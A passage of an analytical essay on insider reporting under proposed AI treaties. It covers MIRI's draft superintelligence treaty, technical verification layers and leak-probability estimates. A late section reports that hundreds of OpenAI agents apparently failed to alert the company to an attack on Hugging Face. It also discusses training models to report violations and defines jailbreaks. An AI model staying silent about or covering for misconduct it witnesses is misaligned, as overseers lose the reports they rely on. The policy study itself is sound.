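The authority could send reports about governments and large companies straight to its inspectors. For a report about a private individual, it would need a judge's permission before anyone searched her home or computer, and it would have to delete the file if the search found nothing. The power to take such reports could also expire every few years unless legislators renewed it. Operation TIPS shows that legislators can stop a reporting programme before it begins, but shutting down one that already has a million participants would be much harder.

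## A draft treaty against superintelligence and its whistleblower article

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a model treaty that sets out who could report forbidden AI work, whom they could tell, and how other countries would protect them. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They offer the text as an example for negotiators to rewrite, and accept that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

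The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members would agree not to build one or let anyone under their jurisdiction build one. The United States and China would lead, because most frontier development takes place there. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that sets policy and approves inspections. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, run reporting channels and collect information from members.

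The draft would cap training runs at 10^24 operations and forbid adding more than 10^23 operations of training to an existing model. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to show their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The limits on research are harder to state as numbers. They cover improved training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish any of this work that the technical body prohibited. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

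### Why spying would not be enough

Each government would rely heavily on its own intelligence services to check on the other. Scher and colleagues think these services would probably notice a large project with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that the services would notice a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers, or work inside military facilities. Insiders could reveal both, and that possibility would discourage cheating.

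The draft is also meant to provide a protection that nuclear inspections lack. The IAEA can receive information from insiders, but neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the agency's inspection agreements protect an informant whose government retaliates.

Scher and colleagues expect some insiders to come forward because governments would sign such an agreement only if many people already feared superintelligence. Some staff on a secret project would then probably share that fear. This is plausible, but a government would try to pick engineers who think the danger is exaggerated.

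In an appendix on finding hidden chips, they rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for checking on other countries, but only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory, where it has stronger tools such as police and complete sales records. These ratings are the team's judgement rather than measurements. Scher and Thiergart had earlier written that whistleblower programmes and interviews were likely to be effective and had strong precedent. That seems too optimistic given the German and Soviet cases.

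### Interviews and embedded auditors

To verify compliance with the research ban, Article IX would require each member to create an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the forbidden areas, explains the limits to them, and punishes violations. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting forbidden discoveries that people make by accident. It is unclear whether people who reported their own discoveries would escape punishment, and a student who feared punishment might keep quiet.

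The technical body could add international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it. The technical body could track where these people work. The two governments could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI companies.

Interviews look manageable if the list of researchers stays short. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in reports on six models, then allowed for companies that publish no such lists. A team interviewing three people a day, 200 days a year, would see 600 people, so nine teams could interview all 5,000 every year. Interviewing the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take 117 teams.

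However, the draft lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct". Governments have a fair reason to want this, since a foreign interviewer could try to recruit the researcher or ask about unrelated secrets. Still, few researchers would expose their government's secret project with one of its officials listening. An observer from a third country would be a better safeguard.

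An embedded auditor might learn more, because employees could get to know her over several months. But she could work only in organisations the technical body already knew about, so neither a secret military laboratory nor the six researchers in their rented office would have an auditor.

Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for tracking researchers' jobs. Governments established the center in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. The comparison suggests that the authority should help researchers find jobs as well as monitor where they work. A ban would put many AI researchers out of work, and an unemployed specialist has more reason to accept an offer from a secret project.

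### Who would count as a whistleblower

Article X protects people who, in good faith, give credible information about a violation to the coalition or to any member government. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with relevant information, which could include a landlord who noticed an unusually high electricity bill. It also protects relatives and close associates who help with the report or are at risk because of it.

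The article also protects people who report other activities that pose "a serious risk of human extinction", even if those activities don't violate the agreement. Someone who exposed a project in a country that had never joined could therefore still ask members for protection. This would have removed one obstacle Mordechai Vanunu might have faced under the nuclear proposals, but the article would not have covered his going to a newspaper or clearly protected his secret photography.

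The word "credible" could also leave honest whistleblowers unprotected. An engineer acting in good faith can't know whether officials will find her evidence credible, and if they don't, she may lose her protection after she has given her name. Requiring only a reasonable belief, as some employment laws do, would be safer.

Members would have to protect whistleblowers from dismissal, blacklisting, threats, violence, imprisonment and restrictions on movement. Contracts that prevented people from making protected reports would be void, including agreements like the one OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. The rule on movement could be especially valuable, given how long Israel has kept Vanunu from leaving. But it forbids only restrictions that punish a report, so a government could still take every engineer's passport on their first day at a secret laboratory, before they had anything to report.

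The technical body would run secure, confidential channels that people could use anonymously, and each member would run a domestic channel connected to them. Revealing a whistleblower's identity without authorisation would violate the agreement. The draft leaves open how the channels would work, which is an important gap for people whose employers monitor their messages. It also mentions "incentives" without specifying any, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that payments might look like rewards for defecting.

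### Asylum and its precedents

Members would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them safe-conduct travel documents, and coordinate their journey. Scher and colleagues recognise that the Refugee Convention might need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to cover AI whistleblowers.

They cite two American laws as precedents. By their account, the CIA Act of 1949 let up to 100 defectors and immediate relatives a year settle permanently in the United States if this served national security or intelligence work. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced technology.

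These laws show that a country can admit hundreds of people with sensitive knowledge, which is probably more than an AI agreement would need. But they let the United States choose people who were useful to it, and did not guarantee entry to every scientist who exposed a violation. An engineer whose evidence embarrassed an American ally might have been much less welcome.

The CIA Act is also an awkward model because it was for defectors. A Chinese prosecutor could point to it as evidence that the treaty's whistleblowers were American spies. The draft would require China, too, to shelter an American who exposed a secret American project, but Scher and colleagues cite no Chinese precedent.

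### Inspectors within 24 hours

Scher and colleagues adapted the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention and shortened its deadlines. Once the council called for an inspection, the accused country would have 24 hours to grant access, compared with five days for an undeclared chemical site under the Convention. In the meantime, officials from a member country could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

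The council could also consider an inspection based on the technical body's own analysis, even if no government had requested one. That would help people like the Sudanese witnesses, who needed a state to take up their case.

A day is still plenty of time to delete files, and the accused could have much longer. The 24 hours begin only when the council calls for the inspection, and the council has no deadline for deciding. If the accusing country first uses the draft's dispute procedure, the accused gets another five days to explain itself, for a total of six. Searches at the gate might catch somebody carrying a hard drive but would not stop anyone from sending the files over a network.

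Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If every inspection followed a single tip with a 5% chance of being true, about one of the 20 would concern a real violation. If inspectors waited for independent evidence that raised the chance to 34%, about seven would. A cheating government might try to use up its quota by arranging false tips about harmless sites and then readily agreeing to the inspections.

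The accused country and the country that requested the inspection would both have to approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved people, which should prevent long arguments over names. But if the accused country could still reject anyone on the list, it would have another way to delay the inspection.

### The accused can vote no

Article III is a more serious obstacle because it requires consensus for all the council's "proactive" decisions. Article X repeats this rule for challenge inspections, and neither article excludes the accused state from the vote. As long as the United States and China are the only council members, either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory or an ally's. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, challenge inspections go ahead by default and the accused state has no vote.

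The consensus rule could also protect a government that punished a whistleblower. Mistreating one would violate the agreement, but the council decides whether a violation has occurred. If that decision also needs consensus, as seems likely, the government responsible could veto it.

Scher and colleagues defend the council's design as reflecting "underlying geopolitical realities". They have a point, because neither country would open a military base to foreign inspectors just because it had lost a vote. Even North Korea, a much weaker country, refused IAEA inspections. A veto would also give the other side a reason for suspicion, since a government with nothing to hide has a reason to let inspectors in.

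An accused country could use its veto to keep inspectors out without breaking any rule. An innocent government might also do this to protect unrelated military secrets. If the accused had no vote, refusing entry would break the agreement, and other members could respond.

After a veto, a member could still turn to Article XII, which allows "protective actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes, if the member has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Members should try measures such as sanctions first, except in an emergency, but they do not need the council's permission to attack. The council reviews the action afterwards, and the draft does not exclude the attacker from voting in that review either.

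So the United States and China would have to agree before inspectors could enter a Chinese site, but the United States could bomb it without a vote. An engineer's letter might be the main evidence for the strike. If the engineer's story was false, as Curveball's was, the veto would have prevented the inspection that could have exposed it.

### Everything goes to both governments

Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates" and forbids it to "filter or withhold" anything from them. The article also requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. The body could not obey both rules if a Chinese engineer signed a report about a Chinese project, because giving China the full report would reveal the engineer's name.

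The ban on filtering is so broad that an engineer would be unwise to count on the specific rule about identities overriding the general rule about sharing. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the sharing clause's examples include inspection results and chip registers but not whistleblowers' names.

Anonymity would only partly solve the problem, because the details in a report can reveal who wrote it. Suppose 500 people work on a secret project and a letter mentions three facts, each known to only a fifth of the staff. If knowing one fact makes a person no more likely to know the others, just 500 × 0.2^3 = 4 people know all three. Security officers could question all four in an afternoon. Leaving out details would make the writer harder to identify, but it would also make the letter less credible.

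There are good reasons to share the original evidence. Neither government would want to depend on summaries from a body it did not control, and American analysts might have doubted Curveball sooner if they had seen the original transcripts. But the clause would also send both governments any forbidden training method that a whistleblower attached as proof. If one country had developed the method in secret, its main rival would then have it too.

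### Lin and Kate send their reports

In a hypothetical case, Lin works at a secret laboratory on a Chinese military base. She sees in a training log that the current run has passed 10^25 operations, ten times the legal limit. China has not declared the site, so the site has no foreign auditors. A Chinese official sits in on her annual interview, and China's domestic reporting channel belongs to the government she would be accusing, so she finds a way to send an anonymous message to the technical body.

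The technical body forwards the message to both capitals. American analysts compare it with satellite images, and the United States asks for an inspection. Meanwhile, Chinese security officers list everyone who could have seen the log. China vetoes the inspection and says the base has nothing to do with AI. The police then arrest Lin for breaking an unrelated security rule. When the United States accuses China of retaliation, China blocks that finding too. Other countries would still owe her asylum, but she has no way to reach them.

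Lin might have been safer writing directly to the American government, because the article protects reports to any member and the clause on unfiltered sharing applies only to the technical body. But American intelligence would have reason to keep her letter to itself, since anything it gave to the technical body would reach Beijing. The technical body would receive fewer reports, and China could more easily present Lin as a spy.

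Kate works for an American defence contractor that is secretly testing a prohibited training method. She has several advantages that don't depend on the treaty. She can talk to a lawyer, contact a member of Congress and probably leave the country. If the government prosecutes her, she can expect an independent judge.

But her message to the technical body would also go to Washington, where investigators could narrow down the suspects in the same way. The United States could veto the inspection and any finding that it had mistreated her. She could cite the agreement in court, but unless Congress had changed the laws on classified information, the judge might follow those laws instead. The draft would protect her if she wrote to Beijing, though few American jurors would see much difference between that and espionage. If she had to flee, she would probably do better in a third country that had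 joined the agreement.

An engineer in France would be in a better position than either of them. France would not have a seat on the first council, so it could not veto an inspection, and the technical body would not have to send her letter to the French government. The draft's protections are therefore weakest in the two countries where most frontier AI is developed.

### An earlier version avoided both problems

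MIRI's previous draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had neither the veto nor the requirement to share everything. Its council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. A majority could approve an inspection, so an accused member could vote against it but not block it alone. A central agency would interview researchers itself and would not have to pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing.

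The whistleblower provisions are nearly identical in the two drafts, but they suited the earlier one better, because the agency receiving reports was more independent of the governments those reports might accuse. In the later draft, Scher and colleagues shifted much of the verification to the United States and China, so that each could satisfy itself while giving up as little autonomy as possible.

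MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, repeats both the veto and the promise of confidentiality. It describes a council that decides unanimously and may never have members other than the United States and China. It also says the technical body must conceal the identity of anonymous sources, but does not explain how this fits with unfiltered sharing. In July, Scher and colleagues published the main paper in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference, but left the treaty text in the appendices of the full report.

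MIRI also argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter and detect attempts by countries outside the agreement to build superintelligence. This does not help if one of the two countries leading the coalition violates the agreement.

A rival draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), combines an international hotline for AI emergencies with protection for people who report unlawful or dangerous development. It gives much less detail on how that protection would work. Its whistleblower article does not mention asylum, for instance, so Lin would have even less to rely on.

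Fixing the conflicts in the MIRI draft would take little text. One new sentence could remove a country's vote on inspections of its own territory. Another could let a small office within the technical body withhold names, identifying details and dangerous methods from every government, with outside reviewers checking that it withheld nothing else. Persuading the United States and China to accept those changes would be harder, since each would give up its power to stop an investigation of itself.

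## Insider reporting compared with technical monitoring of AI

The draft superintelligence agreement would combine chip tracking with reports from insiders, but it leaves open how people would make those reports. Baker and colleagues offer a much more detailed design in their comparison of six ways to verify limits on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. A verifier would need to confirm that a country had described its declared work truthfully and that it wasn't doing undeclared work, either on spare capacity in a known data centre or at a hidden site.

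### Six ways to check

One of the six layers uses security features inside the AI chips. A chip could keep a protected record of the programs it ran, and a verifier could compare the record with the country's declaration without reading the code. This layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But the verifier has to trust a chip that a company in the inspected country may have designed, and countries might have to replace chips whose security was too weak.

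Two layers use separate devices, which both countries could examine before installation. A network tap copies the data that chips exchange during a large computation, so that the verifier can check it against the declared program. An analog sensor measures a physical quantity such as electricity use. The verifier uses its readings to estimate how much computing a data centre did, then subtracts the declared work. The verifier confirms that the declared work happened by repeating parts of it on a small cluster that both sides guard.

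Sensors are fairly imprecise, which matters a lot at a large site. Suppose 10,000 chips each perform 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second for 30 days, for a total of about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the verifier's estimate could be wrong by 10%, the operator could hide 1.3 × 10^24 operations, more than the largest training run that the draft agreement would allow. Baker and colleagues accept that these devices best suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing. The devices are therefore probably most useful in the early years of an agreement, because the computing needed for a model of a given capability falls over time.

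The other three layers depend on people. A whistleblower programme encourages employees to disclose violations. Interviews may expose violations that employees try to hide, because people who have agreed on a false story can still contradict one another. National intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other country's cooperation, and countries with weak agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

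| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | False claims about known chips | Basic versions exist; secure ones need research | High, though software could keep most details confidential | The verifier may not be able to trust the chip |
| Network taps | False claims about known chips | Full coverage needs redesigned hardware | High, with similar protections | They may miss some of the traffic |
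| Analog sensors | Undeclared use of known chips | Simple devices exist; the analysis needs research | Moderate | Large margin of error |
| Whistleblower programme | Anything that staff know and will disclose | Could start soon | Moderate if the rules limit disclosure | Few or loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Anything that staff know, including what they try to hide | Could start soon | High for the people questioned | Staff may lie convincingly |
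| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Already in use | High and uninvited | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The intrusiveness column is a rough judgement based on what each method collects. Some chip features could also let an outside authority restrict what a chip does, which would give that authority considerable power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such restriction.

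In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. They thought developers could design and test one kind of security device for existing chips in less than two years, but that most other technical methods needed years of research. Their rating for whistleblowing concerns how quickly governments could set up a programme, and employees might not use it. Inspection by the people also needed no new technology in 1958, but the nuclear powers did not adopt it.

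### Sending everyone to see the inspectors

Baker and colleagues want employees to report in person, at an office that the verifying country secures near their workplace. Encrypted messaging is not enough, because an employee's computer may contain spyware and her government may be filming her screen.

Visiting such an office would normally mark someone as an informer, which was a problem with the asylum offices Leo Szilard imagined. Under this plan, the employer would have to send relevant staff regularly, and every visit would last the same time, so an engineer who reported a secret training run would stay no longer than a colleague who had nothing to report.

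Interviewing all staff seems realistic for an AI company with a few hundred researchers. It may be impractical for the chipmaker TSMC or Amazon's cloud business, which each employ about 100,000 people, so Baker and colleagues would mainly interview the most relevant staff there. Two half-hour interviews a year with each of 100,000 people would take 100,000 hours, or roughly 60 full-time interviewers. A major treaty could fund that, but persuading a company to let a foreign government meet its whole workforce in private would probably be harder.

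An employer could leave people off the list or send impostors. The verifier could compare the list with published papers and social media, ask questions that a person in the job should be able to answer, and check whether the number of staff is plausible. Each impostor could also reveal the deception. But these checks require the verifier to know that the organisation exists, so the engineer at a secret military laboratory might never receive an appointment.

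During a visit, an employee could read the parts of her employer's declaration that concern her work. If the company has told inspectors that a cluster was used in March to answer customers' questions with an old model, an engineer who trained a new model on that cluster throughout March will know that the declaration is false. She can report this without understanding every limit in the treaty, so letting employees read the declaration helps considerably with Portnoy's third condition, that people can recognise a violation.

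The company would not want foreign inspectors to read its confidential declarations. Baker and colleagues suggest putting them on an ordinary computer in a room with a representative of each side, neither of whom could see the screen. The verifier would take away only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the declaration that changes if the text changes. The verifier could compare this with the hash of the company's official declaration to confirm that employees had seen the same version.

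The rules would also limit what employees could disclose. An engineer could describe a violation in general terms and say where to look for evidence, but she could hand over models, data or code only through a system that kept them confidential. This is safer than MIRI's draft, under which both leading governments could receive a forbidden training method. The two sides would agree in advance which questions the verifier could ask, and employees could tell their employer if the verifier pressed them for trade secrets.

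That last safeguard gives the employer an excuse to question staff after every visit, and a frightened engineer might find it hard to hide what she had reported. Equal visits also won't protect her if her report contains details that only four people know. The verifier could inspect several sites at once to make its source less obvious, but that would cost more and use up inspections.

Baker and colleagues propose supporting the programme with training, asylum, and public statements from political and industry leaders that reporting is legitimate. They also suggest financial rewards, but only for independently confirmed allegations.

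### How many people would have to stay silent?

Developers of large AI models often publish lists of contributors, and Baker and colleagues counted the names for three prominent models or model families. The table repeats the earlier leak calculation for groups of these sizes, now assuming that each person independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting a violation during the project. The chance of at least one report from a group of n people is then 1 − 0.995^n.

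| Group | People | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical small team | 20 | 10% |
| GPT-4, core contributors | 85 | 35% |
| Llama 3, core contributors | 222 | 67% |
| GPT-4, all contributors | 287 | 76% |
| Llama 3, all contributors | 529 | 93% |
| Gemini, core contributors | 712 | 97% |
| Gemini, all contributors | 1,254 | 99.8% |

Companies define contributors differently, so their lists of contributors to a model are only a rough guide to the number of potential witnesses. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 leaves out Microsoft staff who helped with the infrastructure. The lists probably also omit construction workers, suppliers and product staff, some of whom might notice a violation. But compartmentalization could keep many listed contributors from knowing that a training run had broken a limit.

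Vetting would lower the chance further. If a government chose people who were a tenth as likely to talk, each would have a 0.05% chance of reporting, and there would be only a 23% chance that at least one of 529 people reported.

Shared loyalty has a different effect because it makes people's decisions depend on one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the staff believe their government's explanation that the rival power is cheating too. If they believe it, each has a 0.01% chance of reporting. If they don't, each has a 0.99% chance. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of 529 people reports falls from 93% to 52%. With 1,254 people it is only 56%. Adding staff hardly helps because a convincing explanation would persuade nearly all of them.

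This makes an absence of reports much less reassuring. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret project with 529 staff, and then receives no reports. That estimate should fall to about 0.8% if staff decide independently whether to report, but only to about 5% with the shared loyalty in this example.

### What past leaks suggest

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate how often people leak secrets. He wanted to show that supposed conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would involve too many people to stay hidden for long. He based his estimates on three American secrets that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, unreliable forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis.

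He assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least 50%. If N people kept a secret for t years, the yearly chance that any one of them would leak it was then at least

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N).

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Minimum yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
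| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

A project with 529 people would have about a 12% chance of a leak in a year at the FBI rate and about a 0.2% chance at the PRISM rate. Even the FBI rate is only about a twentieth of 0.5%, so these estimates look discouraging for anyone who wants to rely on insiders.

However, Grimes deliberately made the rates low by counting far more people than could have known the secret. For PRISM, he counted the agency's entire staff. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) criticises him for this and for ignoring compartmentalization. The count matters a lot in the FBI case, where only 28 examiners did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. If they were the only people who knew, the formula gives a rate of about 0.44% a year, close to the assumed 0.5%. But 28 is probably too few, since the scandal also involved other parts of the laboratory.

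Hagen also points out a bias in the other direction. Grimes could study only exposed secrets, and including those still hidden would lower the average by an unknown amount. For Biopreparat, which had 50,000 staff and operated for about 16 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, the formula gives a rate below one in a million.

Hagen also considers the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these secrets had not taken part in them. Frederic Whitehurst, for instance, revealed misconduct by his FBI colleagues. Hagen replies that these people still worked inside the institutions. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because an engineer on another team, with no loyalty to the project, might discover a secret training run. But it also makes potential reporters even harder to count.

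A secret only has to last until the plan has worked, as the philosopher David Coady notes in an argument that Hagen develops. At the FBI rate, the chance that any of 529 people would expose a three-month training run before it finished is about 3%. The authority might still learn about the run later, but by then the government would have the model and could have copied it.

The mathematics has problems too. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, noticed that a graph showed the total chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, although an exposed secret cannot become secret again. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), readers also pointed to a mathematical flaw. Robbins thought the error made little difference to the conclusions. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used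 a corrected version that adds up the risk over time.

The corrected version's answers still depend on the unit of time. Working in weeks, Grimes found that a conspiracy among drug companies with 886,640 employees would have a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks. The same rate gives about three years when the calculation is done in years. The choice of unit makes almost no difference for groups of a few hundred people, so it doesn't undermine the figures for AI projects.

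The small number of cases is a more serious weakness. Robbins objects that three examples with guessed headcounts can't support a general rule, and that two of them come from agencies where secrecy is part of the job. All three come from the United States. The rates range from about four in a million to more than four in a thousand, depending on whom one counts. With a range that wide, an authority can't treat an absence of reports as proof of compliance, even when the project is large.

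### Fewer researchers, more machines

Automation could reduce the number of insiders. In 2025, Baker and colleagues already saw AI models becoming more capable of software engineering and AI research. If a project that once needed 529 people needed only 50, the chance of a report would fall from 93% to 22%, still assuming each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting. The chance might fall further because a government could vet and watch 50 people more closely.

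Some people would probably still be involved even if AI systems did all the engineering. Baker and colleagues mention organisational leaders, the staff who build and maintain data centres, and people who oversee the AI systems. But the leaders may have ordered the violation, and a maintenance technician may not know what the chips are computing. Automation would mainly remove engineers, who are well placed to recognise a violation and have less to lose than the leaders if it is exposed. So the people who remain may be less useful as witnesses than one would expect from their number.

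Automation would also leave more evidence that instruments could detect. Unlike a human researcher, an AI researcher needs chips even to think about a training method. A laboratory that replaced hundreds of engineers with copies of a model would need computing power to run them, and it could store records of their work. Some evidence that is now in people's heads would therefore move onto hardware. Inspectors could use it only if they knew where the hardware was and could stop the operator from deleting the records.

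### Could an AI system report a violation?

Baker and colleagues briefly suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A government could remove this behaviour or never train it in. They reply that people would have to do that work, and those people could become whistleblowers. That is true, but there might be very few of them. If each of five people had a 0.5% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one would report is about 2.5%.

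Scher and Thiergart considered a related idea, in which countries agree that their models will not help break treaties. They rated its feasibility as medium and its timescale as "1–100? years". They thought that within a few years developers could probably make the models of the time resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). Making much more capable models reliably follow such principles might be extremely difficult.

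Copies of one model are also poor substitutes for independent witnesses. If 1,000 people each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting, at least one report would be almost certain. But 1,000 copies of a model have the same training, so a false explanation that kept one copy from reporting would probably keep most of the others from reporting too. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently none alerted the company effectively, since it needed a week to trace the attack.

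The operator also controls what an AI system can learn about the project. The operator can give each copy of the system one small task, describe the work as authorised, and erase the conversation afterwards. A human engineer can talk to colleagues or notice a new building across the road, but a model that receives only a few files of code may be unable to tell whether the training run uses 10^23 or 10^25 operations.

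An AI system would then need a reporting channel. If it could contact foreign inspectors whenever it became suspicious, companies would reasonably fear losing trade secrets, and anyone who could write to the system could trigger a report by inventing a violation. With millions of conversations and few real violations, most reports would probably be false. A protected log that inspectors read during visits might be safer than messages sent directly abroad. Secure hardware would again be needed to prevent the operator from altering the log.

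AI could also help with inspection. Scher and Thiergart describe an "evaluations bot" that two countries would build together to examine secret models and report only whether they passed. Because both countries would build and check the bot, neither would have to rely on a model that its rival had trained. Scher and Thiergart rated the broader use of AI for such confidential work as feasible in one to four years, also with medium confidence.

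### What each method adds to the other

Devices in data centres can monitor only the chips that inspectors know about. Insiders may be able to reveal others, because a large hidden data centre needs builders, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and people to handle the money and contracts. Baker and colleagues give the example of a government that hides a data centre under water to avoid detection by satellite. The government might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centres, and that company's employees could report the project.

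Insiders can also help protect monitoring devices. A government that wanted to defeat the devices would need specialists, and there are few of them. One expert told Baker and colleagues that the United States had perhaps 100–200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier could try to identify most of the leading ones and offer them a way to report. Another interviewee said that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip design, because the company has to approve and test it.

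Technical monitoring therefore makes reporting more likely even when the monitoring itself doesn't detect a violation. Suppose a secret project needs 85 people, and deceiving the sensors takes another 50. If each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting the project, the extra people raise the chance of at least one report from 35% to 49%.

Instruments help with Portnoy's fourth condition too, because they let the authority check a report. An engineer who says that a cluster exceeded the legal limit in March is easier to believe if protected records show how much computing it did that month. She can also name the cluster and let inspectors look up the other details, which would make her letter harder to trace to her. Without such records, inspectors would have to rely on whatever files the operator had not deleted.

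The six layers offer less protection than they would if they failed independently. If each independently missed half of all violations, only 0.5^6, or about 1.6%, would escape all six. But the same loyal, well-vetted staff could defeat whistleblowing, interviews and much human spying. If those three layers always failed together, the system would miss 0.5^4, or about 6%. That might be acceptable for large training runs if the three technical layers worked as well as assumed.

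The scheme still wouldn't cover the six researchers in the rented office. If each of them has a 0.5% chance of reporting the others, the chance that at least one does is only about 3%.
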